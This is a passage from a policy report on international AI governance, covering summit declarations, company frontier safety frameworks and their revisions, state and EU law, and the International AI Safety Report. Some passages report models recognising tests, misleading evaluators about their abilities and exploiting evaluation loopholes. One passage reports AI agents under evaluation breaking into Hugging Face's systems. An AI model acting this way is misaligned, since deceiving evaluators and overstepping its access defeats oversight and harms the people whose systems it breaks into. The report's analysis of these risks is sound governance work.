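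For now, the promise to comply strictly with national standards mostly obliges OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to follow voluntary standards they have already accepted. Their national authority is the American government, which has no compulsory safety standards for frontier models and has expressly ruled out licensing them. The promise could become demanding if that policy changed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk.

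The American government published no explanation alongside the text. Its opposition to new oversight bodies is a less convincing reason here than for the Call for Control, because the Paris signatories propose to build on existing arrangements, including the network of testing institutes in which CAISI takes part. The signatories also praise the Call for Control as groundwork and agree that legal frameworks should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, both of which would have been awkward for the administration. The administration was also already pursuing its own deal with the companies. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the White House's voluntary commitment with developers as a path to self-regulation, but saw questions still open.

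On the published lists, Italy and the United States are the only G7 countries that signed neither of the autumn texts. But the Paris Call gave the allies the signatures of companies that train frontier models, which the Call for Control could not. American firms can make promises to Macron that their own government will not make, and Washington has not publicly objected so far.

### The Manchester Compact

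Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at the end of 2026 and wants to use it to reach a larger agreement on AI. In *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. That role may also be why Britain stayed out of the Call for Control that week, since a broker gains little by joining one side first, but the government has not said so.

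Burnham gave the plan a name and some content before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The AI Security Institute had written to him the day before that companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, with high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the proposed "Manchester Compact" has four guardrails:

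- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- **Openness.** Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes like science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes an exchange in which Burnham was a little more specific. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would give them far better access than a tester who receives a finished model for a week or two. He also said that he was borrowing Trump's word "guardrails" so that everyone would be "talking the same language". This was a sensible tactic, because the administration had spent a year and a half replacing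 "safety" with other words, and Britain loses nothing by using one that Trump has already used.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who questioned Burnham, asked whether companies would accept the principles in practice. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him someone needed to intervene. Both may be right, since a company can want rules for the industry and still remove pages from a report about itself.

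The United States has so far been reluctant but has given no formal answer. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting from 4 December, lists American reservations among the main obstacles, along with China's ambitions, divisions within the British government and a tight timetable. Britain first wants agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December.

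Starting with standards gives the plan its best chance of American support. The United States opposes new bodies, but its own agencies write standards and have worked on them with others. The G20 also has an advantage over the G7 because China is a member. But it too works by consensus, so Britain will probably have to choose between a vague text that both Washington and Beijing accept and a stronger one among willing countries. The phrase "coalition of the willing" in the Greek report's headline suggests that the second option is already under discussion.

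### Whether declarations change anything

The promise about thresholds is the simplest argument for calling the declarations empty. In 2024, 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU agreed to work out when a model's risk becomes severe. By November 2026 the Paris signatories still had no shared limits. No government faced consequences for the delay, and few people outside the field noticed it. American behaviour also supports this view. The government kept testing models after it refused to sign in Paris, and signing in New Delhi did not lead it to do anything new.

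Supporters of the summits reply that the main result was the institutions that followed. The evidence here is better, but it varies by institution. The scientific report is the clearest success, because governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park and it is hard to see who else would have. The OECD's 2024 addition on human control is another, since the OECD cited the Bletchley Park discussion as a reason for it.

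It is less clear that the summits led to the testing institutes. Sunak announced the British one about a week before the summit, and the American one followed from plans the Biden administration had already made. Both governments would probably have set up something similar anyway, though the summit gave them a deadline and an audience, which can speed up a bureaucracy a good deal. The summits contributed more to the network between the institutes, because leaders agreed in Seoul that their institutes should cooperate.

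The report seems to have differed from the threshold promise in having somebody in charge. It had a named chair, staff in the British government and a publication date, while the threshold promise had a date but nobody responsible for it. By this standard, the Paris Call's plan for a common testing framework is at risk, and the Manchester Compact is in slightly better shape because Britain's institute has the job of drafting standards. The wording of a declaration is therefore a poor guide to its effects, as Bletchley's text contained fewer promises than Seoul's ministerial statement but led to more results.

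### Who runs the summits, and a proposal to change it

The host of an AI summit decides whom to invite, picks the themes, writes the first draft of the declaration and provides most of the staff. The team disperses after the summit and the next host builds a new one, but nobody is responsible for telling the new host what earlier hosts left unfinished. Countries have volunteered to host through 2028, including Switzerland, which will hold the 2027 summit in Geneva.

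To give the summits more lasting effect, Velasco and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin School, propose that hosts coordinate the agenda and that the series have a secretariat, technical meetings and two tracks of participation. The larger track would stay open to the many countries that now attend, while the smaller one would do sustained work on frontier AI. The fate of the Seoul thresholds strongly supports their case. A secretariat could have convened experts between May and February, circulated a draft and at least made France decide openly whether to drop the subject.

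Under the two-track proposal, most governments would be in the track that decides less, and many of them joined the summit series because they were tired of that position. Brookings found that in the consultations before the UN dialogue in Geneva, governments were the only group to put building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. To them, a track devoted to frontier risks could look like a way for rich countries to set rules for a technology that poorer ones have barely begun to use. Publishing that track's papers and giving every region some seats would help but would not remove the problem.

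Duplication is another concern, because the OECD already has staff who work on AI and the UN has a dialogue and a scientific panel. But China is outside the OECD, and the UN dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, so neither is a perfect substitute. China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. If the summit series stays improvised, governments that want a permanent place to discuss AI may find China's organization more convenient.

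The loose format has also been useful because a host can choose a new theme and bring back a government that disliked the last one. India got the American signature that France could not, but with a text that contained almost nothing about frontier safety. A secretariat would not have persuaded Vance to sign in Paris, and the present administration would probably oppose one as another international bureaucracy.

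A smaller version might avoid that fight. Past and future hosts could pay for a few staff to keep a public list of what governments promised, ask each government once a year what it has done, and pass the records to the next host. This needs no treaty or American permission. Someone would then be responsible for noticing when a deadline like the one set in Seoul had passed, though nothing would force governments to keep their promises.

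## The safety promises companies made at the summits

Governments also used the summits to get promises from the companies that develop frontier models. The most detailed promises came in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies, nine of them American, agreed to state in advance what level of risk they would refuse to accept. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published the safety framework they promised. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on those frameworks.

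### The Bletchley understanding on testing

On the second day at Bletchley Park, leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from nine companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised that they have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. They said the tests should cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. They also planned to share the results, where they safely could, with other countries where a model would be used.

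British officials presented the statement as meaning that companies would no longer decide alone whether their models were safe. But no company promises in it to hand over a model, and it does not specify how long testers should have or what happens after a bad result. It also gives each government a role mainly for models developed in its own country, which left most of the work to the United States.

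Four major developers agreed at Bletchley Park to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access.

### What the companies agreed to in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China joined just before the Paris summit.

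The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with a list of existing good practices that repeats the 2023 White House commitments almost item by item. The new material comes under three outcomes:

1. **Risk management.** Companies assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use, set thresholds for severe risks, explain how they will stay below them, and keep improving their methods.
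2. **Accountability.** They assign people and money to this work and review their internal rules continuously.
3. **Transparency.** They publish how they are carrying out the commitments and explain what part outsiders play. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but should share more with their home governments.

The core of the agreement is that each company sets thresholds at which the severe risks it has chosen would be intolerable unless reduced. The company monitors how close its models are to each threshold and specifies in advance which safeguards it will add. It continues developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish all this in a safety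 framework by the Paris summit.

Setting the limit early helps because a company with a finished model and impatient customers can more easily convince itself that the risk is acceptable. But outsiders have little say in where the company sets the limit. The company should take advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and it may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The text requires that somebody be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold but does not specify who.

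### OpenAI's threshold for hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force in August 2026, shows how such a threshold works. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that accelerates AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. For cybersecurity they are roughly as follows:

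- **High.** The model removes a bottleneck that limits attackers today, for instance by carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. It also needs safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it widely inside the company.
- **Critical.** Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and execute a new kind of attack from nothing more than a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

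OpenAI tests its models during development and before release to see whether they are near a threshold. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, which senior management can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and so had to apply the upper threshold. It tightened its security and extended automatic monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements, and planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

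This was a partial pause, but the framework calls for a halt. OpenAI could reply that it had not confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that the halt applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether it had finished writing a Critical standard.

Eleven days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework and that the new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that by 1 September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

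The threshold led OpenAI to spend money, stop some work and tell the public about a danger it could have kept secret. But OpenAI also assessed its own model, chose its own response and began rewriting the rule within two weeks of having to apply it.

### Who published a framework

On 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit, the testing organisation METR listed eight companies with published safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, whose policy was still a draft. By March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve, adding Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia.

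The number of signatories that had published the promised framework was still twelve in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nine of the eleven American signatories had therefore kept the promise, and none of the three Chinese ones had. The Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

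It is hard to credit the Seoul summit with all twelve frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first ones in 2023 and the Seoul commitments largely generalised what those two companies were already doing. The summit probably mattered more for companies like Amazon and Nvidia, which had no such policy when the idea began to spread.

### How good the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. It used 65 weighted criteria in four groups that counted equally, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on any criterion it did not address, and it scored higher for a firm promise than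 for a statement that the company "may" do something.

The table combines their overall scores with a simpler comparison from the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which records whether each framework contains the main parts of the Seoul mechanism.

| Company | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Capability thresholds (METR) | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) |
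|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
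| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

Only half of the published frameworks contained all three parts, so just six of the 20 signatories had put the whole mechanism on paper.

The median overall score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that much of the gap comes from what companies choose to promise rather than from technical limits. Most frameworks scored reasonably well on setting out who decides whether a model may proceed. They scored badly on finding risks that nobody has listed yet, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

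Every company also scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, the most serious result for the Seoul commitments. If a company describes its limit only as "severe" or "unacceptable" risk, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has crossed it.

The low scores need some context. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational. They also scored only what companies wrote. A careful company with a short framework does badly, while a company that writes firm promises and ignores them does well. The study gives an example of a broken promise: xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to share its test results. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.)

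*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments and produced much higher numbers. The top six companies each reached at least 66 percent. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The two sets of scores are not comparable, because the White House had asked for less than a nuclear regulator would.

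### Promises that companies loosened or tightened

When xAI finalised its framework in August 2025, it dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. For example, xAI had promised in the February draft to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but in the final version it "may" do so. The draft also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version.

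Google DeepMind changed its framework in September 2025. The company described its new thresholds as sharper (Google DeepMind, 2025), but Stelling and colleagues found them less precise. The previous version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the new one referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress. The company also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. In April 2026, it tightened some rules. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it began to assess some risks before they reach the critical level and raised its security standard for models that people could misuse.

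OpenAI had already added a clause to its safety framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

Anthropic's revision was the most controversial. From 2023 the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. According to Semafor, an executive said such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at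 length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. But according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

Anthropic kept its Seoul commitment to explain changes in public. Its new policy is harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold, which contains no exception for competitors' actions. The best defence is that the signatories may define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", and a company could argue that its own model adds little danger if similar ones are already available. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could argue the same. But if every company does, the least careful developer sets the limit for all of them, which a group promise was supposed to prevent.

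### The New Delhi commitments

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

The companies made two voluntary commitments. The first is to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultural settings.

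Fortune (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", but neither concerns dangerous capabilities or the conditions for withholding a model. The Seoul commitments therefore had no successor in New Delhi. The work on languages could still help with safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that its developer tested less. The data on use could also help labour ministries. But India had asked the companies for something other than safety commitments, in line with the move from catastrophic risk to everyday impact that *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues) traces across the four summits.

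### From promises to legal duties

Legislators did more than the later summits to follow up on the promises companies made in Seoul. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and it must cover models that the developer uses only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million each time, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires large developers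 to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for serious harm on a large scale. Developers can choose to sign the code of practice, which offers them a way to show that they comply. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable tiers of risk, which must include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. This requirement prevents a company from listing only limits that it has already passed.

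| Promise in Seoul | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish it and comply with it | Give it to the AI Office |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe thresholds for catastrophic risk | Define measurable tiers, including one not yet reached |
| Do not develop or deploy above the threshold | No general ban; the company must follow its own framework | Proceed only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
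| No penalty | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act |

California's SB 53 thus requires the paperwork but leaves the hardest promise, to pause, up to the companies. If a developer removes a pause from its framework, as Anthropic did, the law does not require the developer to restore it.

Some companies now have a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic published its own compliance framework in December 2025. Separating the two may make lawyers less likely to advise deleting the more ambitious promises, but it may also leave those promises without legal force.

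The law has also led companies to cover more risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category with its own thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework.

### Do voluntary promises delay law?

One worry about voluntary promises is that a government can point to them instead of legislating. In 2024, Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The Trump administration has likewise preferred voluntary agreements with companies.

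Several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected law to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

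On the whole, events have supported Hendrycks. California passed its law 16 months after the Seoul summit, and its drafters could require a kind of document that already existed. Companies found it harder to call the requirement impossible when most large American developers had published a framework voluntarily. The EU had agreed its AI Act before the summit, so the commitments cannot have delayed it, and they gave the code's drafters working examples of thresholds. The evidence about the federal government is weaker either way, because the present administration would probably oppose binding rules even if no company had promised anything.

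The companies have weakened the case for relying on their promises alone. By early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. Anthropic's revision that February was a practical example of this difficulty.

Laws that hold companies to their own promises also risk weakening those promises. If a state fines a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less and to write "may" where it used to write "will". Regulators can reduce that incentive by setting some of the framework's content themselves, as the EU code does with its measurable risk tiers, or by having someone other than the company judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

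## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and how well the known safeguards work. It is the governments' attempt to reach a shared understanding of what AI models can do, which people need for safety thresholds to be useful, whether companies or lawmakers write them. The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support the report, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. The United States had a member on the advisory panel until at least July 2025 but did not back the February 2026 edition.

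### How Bengio's team writes it

The rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Governments advise the chair through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that Britain invited to Bletchley Park can nominate one member, as can the EU, the OECD and the UN. An edition now goes through roughly these steps:

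1. Bengio settles the scope and appoints the writers, most of whom work at universities or non-profits.
2. Outside specialists review early drafts.
3. The panel, a group of senior scientists, companies and civil society organisations comment on a combined draft.
4. The writers decide which comments to adopt.
5. The panel sees a near-final version. If the members cannot agree on a point, Bengio decides, and members who still object can ask for a footnote or a note in an appendix.

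*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) recorded differing views from one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, in two notes. Seoighe found the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did. He also thought the lack of material on human rights assessments was a significant omission. Neither of the two later full editions has a separate page for differing views. Members may have had fewer complaints, or they may have preferred to argue over drafts in private.

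The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies. It can state that a certain kind of test often misses dangerous abilities, but not that governments should require a better one. This makes it easier for China and US allies to advise on the same text, but it also leaves governments with the harder question of how much risk to accept.

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the process. The UK government (2025) agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a suitable long-term international home for it.

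### Why governments do not approve the text

Governments have much more power over the UN climate panel's best-known texts than over the International AI Safety Report. Scientists write a long assessment and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line until they all accept it, while the scientists check that no change contradicts the assessment. A government that has approved every sentence can hardly dispute the findings later. But any government can hold out for vaguer wording, and a full round of assessments takes five to seven years.

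AI changes so quickly that the first full edition of the report needed an update before it was published. The text was finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced test results for a much stronger model, o3, before the report came out in January 2025. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, added a note asking readers to consider these results when reading the risk assessments, and admitted having thought until recently that one of the results was out of reach.

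A government that approves a report may later withdraw its support for the body that produced it. American delegates had approved the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for decades, yet the panel was among the 66 organisations that Trump told the government to leave in January 2026.

The drawback of Bengio's method is that no government has accepted any particular finding. The organisers describe the Safety Report as "backed by" more than 30 countries and organisations, meaning that these support the project and have each nominated an adviser. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of those governments.

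### The editions so far

| Edition | Date | Scope and contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | General-purpose AI; 75 experts; no companies, to avoid conflicts of interest |
| First full report | January 2025 | Wider coverage, including open-weight models (which anyone can download); 96 experts; companies among the reviewers |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New abilities and what they mean for biological, cyber and oversight risks |
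| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Risk management and technical safeguards |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems; over 100 experts |

Bengio introduced the Key Updates because an annual publication could not keep up with the field, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). No new edition or Key Update seems to have appeared since February 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, still cites the February edition, which estimated that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. The best agents now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more.

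### Two findings that became firmer

In May 2024 Bengio's team listed AI-assisted biological attacks among the risks that "could emerge", and noted that researchers disagreed about how likely they were. By October 2025 several leading developers had released their most advanced models with extra safeguards against misuse of their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developers added these safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

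In less than two years, the disputed forecast that AI could help novices develop biological weapons became a reason for companies to change their products. The evidence is still indirect. By 2025 developers could not rule out that their best models could provide such help, but this is weaker evidence than seeing a novice succeed. Ministers in Seoul had named this kind of help as an example of severe risk, but there was no agreed threshold, so companies decided on their own what to do.

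The finding on testing is more awkward for governments, because many of them rely on testing models before release. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues wrote that every method of assessing risk had limits and that none could give quantitative guarantees of safety. In October 2025 they described a small number of studies in which models recognised a test and misled the evaluators about their own abilities or training objectives, but stressed that this evidence came mainly from laboratories. Four months later they wrote that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

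A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2023, when governments at Bletchley Park made testing central to their plans. This is a reason to also monitor models after release and give testers deeper access. Some of the evidence that tests have become less reliable comes from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which testers would miss if they saw only the answers. This suggests that the Call for Control's request for evaluator access matters as much as its demand for compulsory tests.

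Better evidence has not yet led governments to act together. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, which are promises to add a safeguard if a model gains a certain ability. The declaration from India's summit that month included none of the three.

### Who took part for the United States

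Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department was the American panel member for the interim report and the first full report. By 4 July 2025 the member was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The Trump administration still had a member on the panel more than five months after taking office. In October, Bengio's team still said the panel had 30 countries.

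The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, the same ones as in January 2025 except for the United States. Bengio confirmed to the press that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and no official reason seems to have appeared since.

The United States did not back the International AI Safety Report, more likely because of the administration's general retreat from international bodies than because officials disliked the contents. The report does describe growing evidence for several risks that the administration was then playing down. But backing it would have committed the United States to nothing, since panel members give only technical feedback and the report recommends no policies.

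American researchers stayed involved, and at least ten of the 2026 writers work at American universities and think tanks, including Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the Carnegie Endowment. The senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of Biden's term. The safety researcher Paul Christiano had advised on the interim report before moving to the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. OpenAI had not reviewed the previous full edition, so company involvement grew while the government's shrank. Amazon and xAI did not review either edition.

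### What a missing government costs

The US government's decision to withhold its support does little harm to the report's science as long as American experts keep writing and reviewing it. Bengio's control over the wording also limits the harm, because it kept the government from weakening the text. Under the rules of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, an American delegation could have stayed and insisted on weaker sentences.

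The United States' absence from the panel matters more once the report is finished, because Britain expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026*, for instance, summarises the findings and names the Australian who sat on the panel. No American official does this now, although most of the leading AI developers are in the United States.

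Without an American on the panel, the writers may also lose information. CAISI learns things from its tests that academics cannot. An American member could warn the writers that a paragraph was out of date without revealing the secret result behind the warning. The loss may have been small so far, since officials did comment on the 2026 drafts, but it would grow if they stopped commenting.

Diplomats also lose some of the shared scientific basis for agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), citing the precedent of climate change, argued that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. China still has a member on the panel. If Britain uses the Safety Report to argue for the Manchester Compact, Chinese officials will be considering a text that their own nominee advised on. American officials can dismiss it as other countries' science, though they would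 have to explain why so many American scientists helped write it.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that all 193 member states agreed to it by consensus. The United States therefore did not block the panel's creation, but six months later it tried to stop the appointment of its members. It asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

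Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the American mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate". The panel had not yet published anything, so she was objecting to the UN's authority rather than to any finding. Her objection matches the administration's wider opposition to global governance of AI. However, the panel's reports are not binding, so "overreach" is a strong word.

The UN Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them until February 2029. Two are from the United States and two are from China, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Bengio co-chairs this panel as well, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

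The Safety Report and the UN scientific panel were supposed to divide the work. Bengio dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, partly to complement the panel. The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven fields, including the economy, human rights and child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

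The division did not last long, because the UN panel devoted its first thematic brief, on 21 September, to loss of human control, a central topic of the Safety Report. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

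The breach was an obvious subject for another Key Update, but the UN panel reported on it first, in time for the leaders' meetings in New York. Unlike the Safety Report, Bengio's other project, the panel has a mandate from nearly every country and an annual meeting of governments at which to present its work. The Safety Report is still more detailed on frontier models and can devote a whole edition to them without covering agriculture or culture.

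The same person chairs the Safety Report and the UN panel, so the simplest way to avoid duplication would be to move the report to the UN, which would also give it the permanent home that Britain has been looking for. But the United States voted against the UN panel, and a later administration that wanted to rejoin the report would have to reverse that position first. Keeping the report in Britain would make the American seat easier to fill, but the report would still rely on one government for most of its staff.

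## Joint model testing by government institutes

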